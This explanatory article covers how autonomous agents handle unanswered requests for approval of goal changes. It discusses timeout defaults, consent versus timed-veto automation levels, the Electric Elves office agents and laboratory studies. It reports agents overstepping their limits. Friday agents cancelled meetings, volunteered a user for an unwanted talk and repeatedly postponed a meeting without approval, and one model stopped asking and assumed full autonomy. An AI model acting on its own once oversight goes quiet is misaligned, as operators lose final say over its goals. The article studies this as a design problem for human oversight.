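# What an autonomous agent does when approval for a goal change never arrives

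## Requests, silence and the three default rules

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for long stretches. Some can also change their goals, and their designers often require a human to approve the change first. People do not always reply, so the designers must also decide what the agent does then.

An unmanned underwater vehicle might be halfway through a seabed survey when its sonar detects an object that isn't on the chart. Its software sends the support ship a request to break off the survey and inspect the object, but gets no reply. Meanwhile, the vehicle is still moving and its battery is running down.

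A goal is a state of affairs that the agent works to bring about, which at the start is a finished survey. The operator is the person or team whose approval the agent needs, here the crew on the ship. A goal change replaces, adds or drops a goal, and an approval requirement is a rule that the agent may not make a given change until the operator agrees. Surveying the strips in a different order would not be a goal change, because the vehicle would still be working towards a finished survey.

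*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) places the mission, or overarching purpose, in a layer above goals. The mission can stay the same while goals change. Inspecting the object would still be a goal change, even if it served the ship's mission very well. A designer who wanted to let the vehicle skip the request for approval would argue that the inspection serves the mission.

When an agent or its operator stops responding, the agent hasn't necessarily asked to change a goal. Some agents ask only for permission to take an action toward a goal they already have, and others never ask. For example, the goal-reasoning vehicles that a US Navy research group tested at sea switched goals without requesting approval.

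The software behind such proposals belongs to a field called goal reasoning. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) defines it as the process by which agents keep reasoning about the goals they are pursuing and may change them as a result. The paper's simplest model has four steps. The planner produces each plan along with the states it expects after every action, and the agent first compares its sensor readings with those expectations. In the example, it expected flat sand and got a hard echo. Next, it generates an explanation for the mismatch, such as a wreck, and then formulates a goal in response, such as inspecting the wreck. Finally, it selects one goal from all those pending and passes it to the planner. An approval requirement comes just before this selection, so the agent may formulate any goal but may not start planning for a new one until it is approved.

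Aha also gives Michael Cox's formal version, a function β(s, g) → g′ that takes the current state s and the current goal g and returns a goal g′, which may be the same as g. Requiring approval in effect adds the operator's answer as a third input, and a timeout rule determines what the function returns if no answer arrives.

Designers want such agents where nobody can work out the right goal for every contingency in advance. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) repeats this rationale along with Aha's definition. Aha adds a second condition, that the operator is not always available, because an operator who was always there could simply control the machine continuously. Together, these conditions mean that an agent is most likely to propose a new goal where its request is likely to get no answer, which is a problem for anyone who relies on approval.

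### What silence can mean

The vehicle's request may never have reached the ship. It may have arrived while the crew were busy hauling another vehicle out of the water, or someone may have read it and still be thinking. The crew may have sent a reply that was lost on the way down. Or they may have chosen not to reply because they think the original order already answers the request.

The vehicle usually cannot tell whether its request got lost, the crew are still thinking, or the reply got lost, because in each case it receives no message. Yet these cases call for different responses. If the request got lost, sending it again is easy and may solve the problem. If the crew are thinking, the vehicle should wait, since a second request would be a nuisance. If the reply got lost, the operator has already decided, possibly against the change. A delivery receipt would help by ruling out a lost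 request, but receipts travel over the same bad link, so a missing receipt could mean that either the request or the receipt was lost.

Aha describes software that flies unmanned wingmen for a fighter pilot, who may become unavailable, "distracted or departed". A distracted pilot will soon be back and may be annoyed by what the wingmen did in the meantime, but a departed pilot will never answer.

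Operators are also more likely to stay silent when they are overloaded. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, quotes the engineer William Rouse's observation that people tend to have the least attention to spare for an automated aid when they need it most. He also reports an experiment in which tired subjects handling several tasks were less likely to switch on automation they were supposed to use. An operator's failure to respond may therefore result from the emergency that prompted the request, so it is weak evidence that the operator has no objection.

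According to Aha, most goal-reasoning agents stick to their commands unless they are in a fully autonomous mode, for example because the operator is unavailable. In that mode they may consider other objectives, within the limits of what the operator intended. The system therefore needs a way to decide when a slow operator counts as unavailable, and it often uses a timeout. When the timeout expires, the agent stops waiting for an answer and applies its default.

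### Three defaults

Under proceed-by-default, the agent makes the change it proposed, so the survey vehicle leaves its course to inspect the object. The best reason to use this rule is that a danger will arrive before the answer does. Inagaki's example is a ground-collision avoidance system for combat aircraft, which warns the pilot to pull up and takes control if the pilot does not respond.

That example is hard to dispute, but it concerns an action rather than a change of goal. The computer that pulls the aircraft's nose up serves a goal everyone on board already had, which is to avoid hitting the ground. A vehicle that abandons a survey because nobody replied is replacing the operator's goal with its own judgement about what the operator ought to want, and urgency alone does not justify letting it do so.

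Under hold-by-default, an agent that gets no reply does not change its goal. The operator chose the current goal, and an unanswered message does not show that they no longer want it. The rule also prevents an agent from gaining permission by asking when the operator is unlikely to answer.

The remaining default rule is for the agent to switch to a fallback goal when no answer comes. The fallback is neither the old goal nor the proposed one. The survey vehicle, for example, might surface and return to its launch point. This rule makes most sense when both of the other goals may have become unsafe. People can choose and test the fallback in advance, when they have time to think.

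Aha's group built something similar into a system for coordinating robot teams after natural disasters. Each vehicle has contingency behaviours, such as landing an aircraft or returning to base to refuel, and the system generates the vehicle's controller from a formal specification that the controller is guaranteed to satisfy. Readings such as low fuel trigger these behaviours. An unanswered request does not, but a designer could add a timeout as a trigger. The guarantee covers only whether the vehicle follows its specification, so whoever writes the specification must judge where landing is a good idea.

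The instruction "hold until approved" is ambiguous. The survey vehicle could continue the survey, in which case it leaves the object behind and may not find it again, or it could circle where it is, which keeps the inspection possible but uses up battery and gets nothing done. Two engineers on the same project could each implement a different reading in good faith.

Stopping is not always the cautious choice either. Inagaki discusses an engine failure during take-off, when the pilot has a second or two to recognise the alert, assess it, decide what to do, and begin braking if that is the right response. Under the standard rule, the pilot should abandon the take-off below a speed called V1, but from V1 onwards should continue it and then make an emergency landing. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. A fixed rule of stopping when in doubt would therefore be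 wrong from V1 onwards.

### The four settings of a timeout rule

Two agents that both wait five minutes for approval can behave quite differently, because the length of the wait is one of four things the designer has to set.

1. **When the clock starts.** It could start when the agent sends the request, when the request arrives, when a screen displays it, or when a person opens it. These can be far apart. Inagaki notes that if an engine catches fire during take-off, the aircraft may hold back the fire bell until it reaches some height, such as 400 feet, or until some time, such as 25 seconds, has passed since V1. A 20-second clock that started when the sensor detected the fire could run out before the pilot had heard anything.
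2. **How long it runs.** Pilots should begin the manoeuvre that a mid-air collision warning advises within five seconds, while a request to redirect a survey could reasonably wait an hour. The right length depends on what delay costs and on how much a human answer is worth, a trade-off that an office system called Electric Elves turned into an explicit calculation.
3. **What happens at the end.** The agent proceeds, holds or adopts its fallback goal. The collision warning shows that a deadline for the human need not come with any action by the machine. The system Inagaki described had no connection to the controls, so if the pilot did nothing for five seconds, the aircraft carried on along its path.
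4. **What the agent does with a late answer.** A yes may arrive when the object is already far behind the vehicle. A no may arrive when the vehicle has already left its survey line. The agent can discard the late message, obey it as a fresh command, or check whether it still makes sense.

Designers seem most likely to forget the last of these, although goal-reasoning software has a natural place for it. In the Goal Lifecycle, a fuller model from Aha's group, the agent can defer a goal without deleting it, and before pursuing any goal it checks that the prerequisites hold and that it has the resources. A late approval could go through the same check, so that the vehicle would not turn back for an object it no longer has the battery to reach. A late refusal is harder to handle because the agent has to be able to stop what it has begun, and after some changes it can't return to its earlier goal.

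### Consent and veto

The usual vocabulary here comes from work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything and ignores the human. Levels 5 and 6 matter most for this section. Level 5 is consent, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. Level 6 is veto, where the computer carries out its suggestion unless the human stops it within the time allowed, known as the veto window.

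The computer may do the same work at both levels and show the same proposal on the screen. If nobody answers, the proposal fails under a consent rule, which holds by default, and goes through under a veto rule, which proceeds by default.

The wording of level 6 has changed over the years. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the original three-page table, in which the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Most people know the scale from a condensed list. Inagaki prints a 1992 version by Sheridan, and Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reprints one from 2000; both give the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The table in *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018) includes an option to veto before implementation but doesn't mention time.

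A system that gave a busy operator two seconds to object would not qualify as level 6 under the 1978 wording, which requires plenty of time, but it would easily qualify under the later wording. A designer can therefore cite the same scale for a veto that works and for one that nobody could use.

Johnson and colleagues also note that the original table breaks each level into functions such as selecting, approving and starting an action, but has no function for stopping one. They suspect this was an oversight. They add that the phrase about plenty of time implies that a human is watching the computer's activity all along. An operator who looks away under a consent rule may miss an opportunity, but one who looks away under a veto rule leaves the decision to the machine.

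Inagaki notes that the human has the final say up to level 5, but not from level 6 upwards, which violates a principle widely held in aviation that a human should always have final authority. He does not think the principle should always apply. In a computer simulation of an emergency at a nuclear plant, he and two colleagues compared levels 5, 6 and 7 for a procedure that included shutting off the coolant flow in a pipe. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish, while level 7, at which the computer acts first and tells the human afterwards, was best for the operator's mental workload. The operators were modelled with assumed error rates, so the result shows that a veto can save time, but not how well real people use one. A committee of the US National Research Council was more cautious about air traffic control. It favoured heavy automation for gathering and analysing information,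 but wanted human controllers to go on making the decisions, with some decision aids as the exception.

The scale has many critics. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls it "mind-limiting" because it puts automation and human control on a single line, as if more of one had to mean less of the other. Levels 5 and 6 support this criticism because they can involve the same amount of automation and differ only in control. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) still used the scale to sort data-analysis software, and found examples of only five of the ten levels. One program in the review proposes to merge or split groups of documents, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and acts if the user clicks the accept button. Whether a rule with a time limit and a button is consent or veto depends on what the program does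 if nobody clicks.

A more basic difficulty with applying the scale to goals is that its levels describe decision making for "a single elemental decisive step", a phrase Johnson and colleagues quote from the title of the original table. Merging two groups of documents is one step, but when the survey vehicle changes its goal, it commits to a new plan and every turn, dive and sonar sweep in it. If silence counts as approval, all of these actions are approved after one missed message.

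## Electric Elves: office agents that decided after five minutes

In 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California gave its members software agents to handle office chores, in a system called Electric Elves. Each member had one agent, named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user's location through a handheld computer with a GPS receiver. If the user was going to be late for a meeting, Friday could delay it and notify the other users through their own agents. It could also volunteer its user to give a research talk, and order lunch. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe how they first had the agents wait indefinitely for an answer, then had them decide for themselves after five minutes. Both approaches caused problems.

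The operator here was usually Friday's own user, who nearly always knew better than Friday whether he or she would make the meeting. Friday had the user's rough location and some rules about past behaviour. But it couldn't ask about everything, because a dialogue box every few minutes would interrupt the user's work.

Friday mostly asked about actions. The paper formally describes Friday's goal as the success of a joint activity such as a meeting, and moving a meeting by fifteen minutes is just another way to hold it. Cancelling is a harder case because the group drops an objective, and volunteering somebody for a talk gives that person a new one. Both would count as goal changes under the definition used for the survey vehicle. Scerri and colleagues instead treat all of these as decisions that Friday can hand to whoever would make them best, and the five-minute limit applied to cancelling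 and volunteering as well.

### How Friday learned when to ask

The early version of Friday learned which decisions to leave to its user. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes a dialogue box that opened when Friday detected that its user would be late. The box gave the reason, listed options such as delaying the meeting by five minutes or cancelling it, and had a checkbox for whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. A standard learning program, C4.5, used the answers to build two decision trees, or branching sets of rules. One predicted which option the user would pick, and the other predicted whether the user would want Friday to ask first.

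The group tried this on five people for two weeks and published results for two of the more experienced users. One user's agent stopped making errors after ten meetings, and that user gave it full autonomy. The other user's agent kept making errors, apparently because the user's choices varied from meeting to meeting, and that user gave it no autonomy.

When the rules left a decision to its user, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer. This policy of holding by default with no timeout failed quickly in an office. Colleagues lost time sitting in a meeting room while one user's Friday waited for a reply that never came.

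The group then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. Results improved, but once the agents ran around the clock, they produced several failures, four of which the paper lists.

Scerri and colleagues connect two of these to the timeout. David Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose. Milind Tambe's Friday had over-generalised from a few training examples, and when the timeout came, it acted on the bad rule and volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give.

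The other two errors happened without a timeout. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, again because it had over-generalised. One Friday agent delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It applied its learned rule correctly at every step, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

The five-minute limit also overrode part of what Friday had learned about which decisions users wanted to make themselves. Friday asked the user when its rules indicated that they wanted to make that kind of decision, but if they didn't answer in time, it acted on its own guess about what they would have picked. Even for a user who had withheld all autonomy from Friday, as one did in the trial, Friday would have made every decision that took the user longer than five minutes.

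### How many decisions a five-minute limit takes

The share decided by timeout is the fraction of requests that the default settles because no person answered in time. It is easy to calculate if reply times are exponential, which means that the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same however long the silence has lasted. With a mean reply time m and a timeout T, the share is

exp(−T/m)

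Scerri and colleagues use exponential reply times in their own model and consider them a reasonable approximation for people who move around. They also estimate the means. A user with a dialogue box on a workstation replied in five minutes on average, and a user reached through a handheld took an hour. People took about two days to decide whether they wanted to give a talk. Putting T at five minutes gives these shares:

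| Request | Mean reply time | Share decided by timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue box at a workstation | 5 minutes | 37% |
| Message to a handheld | 1 hour | 92% |
| Whether to give a talk | 2 days | 99.8% |

These figures are calculated from the estimated means, as the paper does not report how many requests timed out. They suggest that fewer than two in a thousand requests about talks would have been answered in time, so Friday would almost always have decided without its user's answer. This makes Tambe's unwanted presentation look close to inevitable.

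Setting the timeout equal to the average reply time is less fair than it sounds, because 37% of the decisions then go to the default, whatever the average is. Reducing that share to 5% takes a timeout of three times the average, which here would be 15 minutes, three hours or six days.

The mean reply time isn't fixed either. Scerri and colleagues point out that a user given many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly, and that their model leaves this out because it treats each decision separately. If a busy morning doubled the mean reply time at a workstation to ten minutes, the agent would decide 61% of requests itself under the same timeout.

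### Strategies for handing over a decision

Earlier systems mostly chose once between acting alone and asking, and assumed that anyone they asked would answer promptly. The group replaced that single choice with a sequence of steps planned in advance, which it called a transfer-of-control strategy. The agent works through the steps until it or a person makes the decision. Some steps hand the decision to a person or back to the agent. Others change the arrangements with the rest of the team, such as by postponing the meeting, and the group wrote any step of this kind as D.

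In this notation, H(5)A means that the human has up to five minutes to decide, and if no answer comes, the agent decides. H alone means that the agent asks and waits indefinitely, and A alone means that it decides without asking. Friday began with H and moved to H(5)A. Under a longer strategy such as HDHA, the user gets some time, the agent postpones the meeting, the user gets more time, and the agent decides only if the user still hasn't answered.

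To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each, which is the average value of the result once every possible reply time has been weighted by its probability. For "ask, then decide alone at time T", with the symbols slightly simplified, it is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Qh(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) · [Qa(T) − W(T)]

where

- t is the time since the agent asked, and T is the timeout;
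- P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t;
- Qh(t) is the expected quality of the human's decision at time t, which covers both the chance that it is right and the cost if it is wrong;
- Qa(T) is the same thing for the agent's decision at the timeout;
- W(t) is the total cost of having left the decision unmade until t, such as the time of people sitting in a meeting room;
- S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by T.

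The integral covers the cases in which the human answers in time. The remaining term covers those in which the human does not, and S(T) equals the share of cases decided by timeout.

In the formula, the user's answer counts only because it is likely to be better than Friday's, not because the user has a right to decide. If the two were equally good, the best strategy would be never to ask. That seems acceptable for lunch orders, but it doesn't suit an approval requirement, where the operator is supposed to have the final say even if the agent's judgement is as good as theirs.

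### When a finite timeout pays

A simple case shows when it makes sense to ask, wait a while and then give up. The working here is a derivation from the formula and does not appear in the paper. Suppose that Qh and Qa are constant, that waiting costs a steady w per minute, and that replies are exponential with mean m. The human answers in time with probability 1 − exp(−T/m). The average wait, counting the waits that the timeout cuts short, is m(1 − exp(−T/m)). Substituting both gives

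EU(T) = Qa + (1 − exp(−T/m)) · (Qh − Qa − wm)

A finite timeout never beats both acting at once and waiting forever, because the timeout T appears only in the factor 1 − exp(−T/m), which rises from 0 towards 1 as T grows. If Qh − Qa is larger than wm, a longer timeout is always better, so the agent should wait forever. If it is smaller, a longer timeout is always worse, so the agent should act at once. If they are equal, the timeout makes no difference.

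In this example, Qh = 10, Qa = 1 and m = 60 minutes. The paper assumes the same tenfold gap in quality for some of the more important meetings.

| Waiting cost per minute | Act at once | 5-minute timeout | 1-hour timeout | Wait for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.24 | 2.90 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.76 | −0.90 | −2 |

At 0.1 a minute, the five-minute timeout captures very little of the benefit of waiting, because the human rarely answers in time. At 0.2, the agent should act immediately, so the timeout only delays it by five minutes.

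This is because reply times are exponentially distributed. After an hour of silence, the expected further wait is still 60 minutes, so the agent has no new reason to change its decision. At 0.1 a minute, it always expects to lose 6 by continuing to wait, against a gain of 9 from getting the human's decision, while at 0.2 it always expects to lose 12.

Under the general condition in the paper's Lemma 1, an agent should eventually take a decision back if, at some moment before the deadline, the expected cost of leaving it with the human exceeds the difference in quality between their decisions. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for steady costs and a constant chance of reply: an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the human indefinitely. This assumes that the agent was right to hand the decision over in the first place, which it wasn't at 0.2 a minute.

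Waiting another minute is worthwhile if the chance of a reply in that minute, multiplied by Qh − Qa, exceeds the cost of waiting that minute. In the example, this product is 9/60, or 0.15, which lies between the two waiting costs. A finite timeout is worthwhile when the product exceeds the waiting cost at first but falls below it later.

This can change if the cost of waiting accelerates. Suppose it starts at 0.05 a minute and rises by 0.01 each minute, as it might when people have gathered in a room and are growing impatient. It reaches 0.15 a minute after ten minutes, so ten minutes is the best timeout. That timeout is worth about 1.5, compared with 1 for acting at once and −29 for waiting forever.

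A falling chance of a reply has the same effect, even at a steady cost. Suppose Friday's user is equally likely to be at the desk, with a mean reply time of five minutes, or to have gone home and won't answer. Friday can't tell which, but each silent minute makes it more likely that the user has gone home, as with the distracted or departed pilot. With the same Qh and Qa and a steady cost of 0.2, Friday should give up after a little over ten minutes.

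For Friday's meetings, the paper assumes that the penalty for waiting rises exponentially, which strongly favours a finite timeout. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gives 14.8 for deciding alone, −277 for asking and waiting forever, and 41.9 for asking and then deciding after a timeout. This last option beats both alternatives in five of the six situations the paper tabulates. In the sixth, a large meeting with the user away from the department, it ties with deciding alone.

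In that sixth situation, the model values waiting forever at minus 200,000 trillion, which is unrealistically large for the harm a late colleague can cause. Scerri and colleagues chose an exponential because it made the mathematics cleaner, and say a polynomial could also have worked. The ranking would probably survive a gentler curve, since people get more annoyed the longer they wait. But anyone who wants to justify a timeout with this model has to show that the harm from waiting accelerates in their own case, or that silence makes a reply less likely, because otherwise the model supports only acting immediately or waiting indefinitely.

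The length of the wait matters too. By the paper's calculation, H(5)A does well when the user's and Friday's decisions are about equally good, but very badly when the user's are ten times better, which is when approval is worth having.

### Buying time

Action D changes the problem without settling it, which gives the user more time to answer. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the penalty for remaining undecided falls back to its level 15 minutes earlier, when nobody was in the room yet. In exchange, the team incurs a fixed penalty for the inconvenience.

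By Lemma 2, a delay is worthwhile if it reduces the expected cost of waiting by more than the delay itself costs. In the group's worked model, the benefit is greatest when the user is moderately likely to reply. Friday gains nothing from a delay if the user almost certainly won't answer, and doesn't need one if the user is about to answer anyway.

A third lemma shows that no single number of delays is best in every case, because any number is best for some combination of costs and reply times. In an office, however, each further delay annoys people more than the one before. The group's later version effectively forbade a fourth postponement of the same meeting, to prevent a repeat of the case in which an agent postponed a meeting nearly 50 times.

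When Friday postpones a meeting, it still affects other people without waiting for its user's approval. In four of the six tabulated situations, the later version's policy was to delay the meeting twice before handing the decision to the user. Delays are easier to defend than a wrong cancellation because colleagues can usually tolerate a meeting that starts 15 minutes late. But an agent that must ask before doing anything important can still rearrange a lot before it asks. For some decisions, delay isn't practical. When the agents held auctions to choose the next speaker for the research meeting, rescheduling the meeting was too disruptive to be useful.

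### The version that planned ahead

The group replaced the decision trees with a Markov decision process, a model of the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each result, and the rewards and penalties. A standard algorithm then works out the best action in every situation. The model for one meeting had 2,800 situations, which combined factors such as the time, the user's location, any reply so far and whether the meeting had already moved. Friday could ask, wait, delay the meeting, or announce that its user would or would not attend.

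This version had no fixed five-minute limit. Under one policy it produced, the agent asked the user, waited, and delayed the meeting by 15 minutes without approval if no answer came. The timing depended on the meeting and the user's location. Because the model planned ahead, it chose one long delay over several short ones. It also penalized mistaken cancellations heavily, so it asked the user before cancelling.

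Ten people used this version heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. Friday's share includes delays it made without asking anyone, so it does not measure how often a timeout decided the change. In five of seven auctions for a speaker's slot, the agents picked the speaker, once with bids from only four of the nine users. People decided the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

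None of the four failures happened again. Scerri and colleagues say the remaining mistakes were typically about as serious as asking the user a few minutes too early. This is good evidence that the new version was much better than the old one in that office, but weaker evidence about other places, because the people judging the agents included their builders and no comparable group worked without agents. Some users also adapted to their agents by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting.

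The auctions did not need the elaborate model. The penalty for waiting was the same from week to week and bids came in at a fairly regular pace, so the group tried replacing the general code with three lines that waited for people until a calculated time and then decided. On the logs of three past auctions, the two versions closed the bidding within a few hours of each other. A simple timeout can therefore work well if conditions are stable and someone has worked out its length for that particular decision.

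The group also varied the model's settings to see how often Friday would ask. As the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting rose, the number of situations in which it asked went up and then down again. Friday decided by itself when the penalty was low, because its mistakes also carried little penalty, and when the penalty was very high, because it couldn't risk a slow answer, even though its decisions were now poor. Once the expected reply was slow enough, Friday stopped asking and assumed complete autonomy. This was the correct solution to the problem the group had set, but it would alarm an operator who thought that the agent needed permission.

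Later accounts of the project focus more on privacy and social norms. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) draws lessons about both, as well as autonomy, from seven months with almost a dozen agents. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 44* describes the project as a failure to respect privacy and office norms, and its summary does not mention the cancelled meetings.

### Constraints that the user sets

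Users sometimes wanted more control over Friday than a well-tuned calculation gave them. The group therefore built a tool that let users forbid Friday from entering certain situations or taking certain actions in them, or require it to eventually reach a situation or take an action. Some users forbade their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. Users could also forbid every action except asking the user, for example when they were in their office at meeting time and knew they would always answer.

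A constraint of that last kind is a real approval requirement. The algorithm compares policies first by whether they break a prohibition, then by how many of the requirements they meet, and only then by expected utility. Friday therefore cannot break a prohibition to avoid waiting, however much the delay lowers expected utility. If every action in some situation is forbidden, the situation itself becomes forbidden, and so does any earlier action that might lead there.

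Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent following the resulting policy has zero probability of breaking a prohibition if the algorithm marks its starting situation as safe. The proof applies to the agent's model of the world, which can be wrong. If the GPS receiver places a user outside the building when she is at her desk, a rule about what Friday may do while she is at her desk won't help her.

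The group merged the constraints from all its users into ten distinct rules. These eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the version the group tested and cut the average number of available actions in the rest from about 3.3 to 2.5. They also reduced the time needed to work out a policy by 28%. But no single user was able or willing to write ten rules, so most of Friday's behaviour still came from the designers' estimates of costs and reply times.

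Those estimates also assumed that a user who answered was always right. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe dropped that assumption in *Improving Adjustable Autonomy Strategies for Time-Critical Domains* (2009). In their model, the human and the agent can disagree, and the agent plans for the time they need to resolve the disagreement. The model also treats time as continuous, whereas Friday's model divided it into steps, so the agent can calculate more exactly when to hand over a decision or take it back. The agent can interrupt an action at any moment, including an attempt to resolve a disagreement that is taking too long. They tested the approach in a simulated disaster response, where waiting for the operator and disagreeing with the operator both use up limited time.

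## Experiments comparing consent with a timed veto

Friday's designers had to estimate how quickly people reply, and at first they assumed that anyone who replied was right. Laboratory studies have tested people's speed and accuracy, mostly with simulated unmanned aircraft. In these studies, a person supervises a computer that makes proposals, such as marking a vehicle in a photograph as a target. Researchers in this field call the consent rule "management by consent" and the veto rule "management by exception".

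A consent rule protects against a supervisor who doesn't answer in time, but not against one who answers and lets a bad proposal through.

In an early comparison, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise several simulated aircraft at different levels of automation. *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) reports that consent gave participants higher mission efficiency and better situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening and what will happen next) than exception. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that consent also outperformed manual control. Later studies found much smaller differences.

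### Whether people answer in time

Ruff and four colleagues ran two follow-up studies, published in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, the proceedings edited by Vincenzi (2004). Participants worked through a queue of photographs in which software had already drawn red boxes around what it classified as targets. They corrected the boxes and then accepted or rejected each image. They also accepted or rejected new routes, responded to a status light and identified unknown aircraft.

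Most of these proposals were requests to take an action. Rerouting around a threat kept the same goal, but rerouting to a newly found target added an objective, so it was a goal change.

In the first study, participants supervised two or four aircraft. They took an average of 12 seconds per image under both consent and the timed veto, far less than the time allowed, so the automation rarely acted without them. Ruff's group called its comparison of the two rules questionable for this reason. Performance hardly differed between the rules and depended more on the number of aircraft. Participants supervising four aircraft were slower and less likely to respond before the automation acted.

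The second study therefore shortened the window. Sixteen people each supervised four aircraft in four 16-minute trials. The time limit was 40 or 15 seconds for images and 15 or 10 seconds for routes. The study also made the route decision harder by requiring participants to read three figures and apply a rule, such as accepting the route if one fuel level plus half of another came to more than 5 and resources were low.

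The automation processed 1% of the images in trials with the longer limit and 12.4% in trials with the shorter one. If each mission had 66 images, like the four-aircraft missions in the first study, that is an average of less than one image per trial with the longer limit and about eight with the shorter one.

With a mean response time of 12 seconds, the exponential formula used for Electric Elves predicts that 4% of responses would miss a 40-second window and 29% would miss a 15-second one, which is more than the experiment found. One likely reason is that people working through a queue at a screen take a fairly regular time over each item, unlike an office worker, who may be anywhere. Another is that people hurried, since they processed images fastest when they had a veto and only 15 seconds to use it.

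Participants rated the veto rule as more work and more difficult with the short time limit than with the long one, while under consent the limit made little difference to their ratings. The researchers had expected the veto rule, also called management by exception, to reduce workload. They suggest that it increased workload because a wrong action could go ahead if the person was slow. Reynolds later cited this work as showing that the veto rule also led to poorer performance, but the second study found no such loss.

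Reynolds ran a similar simulation with 24 students: eight student pilots, eight trainee air traffic controllers and eight human factors students. Each flew one mission under each rule, with 15 images per mission and target-recognition software that was right 80% of the time. Under the veto rule, the software processed an image after 15 seconds unless the participant did so first or pressed a button to restart the clock. No participant let the clock run out more than once.

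The table shows his results next to those he quotes from an earlier study by Wasson (2005), which used the same missions and 80% reliability.

| Measure | Consent | Timed veto |
|---|---|---|
| Images processed correctly, Reynolds | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Images processed correctly, Wasson | 89% | 88% |
| Mean time per image, Reynolds | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Mean time per image, Wasson | 4.6 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
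| Workload score, Reynolds | 37.8 | 38.6 |
| Self-rated situation awareness out of 5, Reynolds | 4.15 | 4.19 |

None of the differences between the rules in Reynolds's study was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the two rules work equally well, because people who answer in under four seconds when the limit is 15 seconds do the same task under either rule. Most participants found the veto option more of a nuisance than a help.

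### Whether they notice a bad proposal

Reynolds's figures also give a rough estimate of how many of the software's errors people caught. At 80% reliability, the software was wrong on about three of the 15 images in a mission, and participants ended up with about 0.7 wrong. Even if all of the participants' errors were uncorrected software errors, they caught more than three-quarters of the software's mistakes. The same calculation for Wasson's participants gives at least two-fifths.

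Those mistakes were mostly easy to spot. Threatening and harmless vehicles had different colours, and participants said they could judge most images at a glance, while a few were so unclear that looking longer didn't help.

Airline pilots did worse on a harder task in Olson and Sarter's (2001) *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, as when an aircraft cannot descend quickly enough to reach a required height while also slowing to a required speed. In others, the instruction was sound but the automated flight systems carried it out inappropriately.

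The automation needed the pilots' consent to act, but they often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the proposed action. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* reports that detection was especially poor when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction. Rereading the instruction will not reveal this kind of fault, so a pilot has to work out what the automation is about to do and compare it with what the controller wanted.

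This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on an approval requirement. Holding by default prevents a change when the operator doesn't respond, but the pilots consented without understanding what they were consenting to. A longer wait might have helped those who were short of time, but a different default would not have.

Reliable automation can also make people less watchful. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise a series of experiments in which participants assigned tasks to several aircraft and chose new routes for them. When more of the routing was automated, participants seemed to become complacent and missed a routing error that followed a run of correct proposals. In an earlier one of these experiments, participants took longer with high automation because they were checking its work. The high and low levels differed in how many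 steps people did by hand, so neither result can be attributed to a change of default.

### A veto over firing

Mitchell and colleagues studied a higher-stakes veto in simulated bombing missions. Twelve people, nine of them US Air Force officers or officer cadets, each directed four aircraft through two 30-minute missions, with three people at each of four automation levels. At the three lower levels, the operator had to press buttons to arm and fire at each target. At the highest level, the aircraft armed and fired by themselves, and a countdown box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so that the operator could veto the action.

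The automation followed its rules, but the plan could go out of date. During each mission, a red message and a sound alerted the operator that certain targets should no longer be attacked. An operator who missed the message might bomb one by hand or, at the highest level of automation, fail to stop the aircraft from bombing it. The quieter mission nominally had two such opportunities for error, and the busier one had three.

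The participants destroyed eight withdrawn targets, about 13% of the 60 nominal opportunities. Seven of the eight were in the busier mission. According to the executive summary, the veto level had more of these strikes, but the differences between levels were not statistically significant, and the suggestive trend was toward more errors at both the veto and fully manual levels. With only three people per level, one inattentive participant could have produced that trend.

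The veto level did well on other measures. It had the highest performance scores, although in the busier mission it was significantly better than only one other level. Its aircraft also spent the least time waiting for attention. But participants did not rate it as less work. Those using it answered commanders' questions about as slowly as people at the manual level, which suggests they had little attention to spare. Mitchell and colleagues think these participants had to work harder to track actions they were not carrying out themselves.

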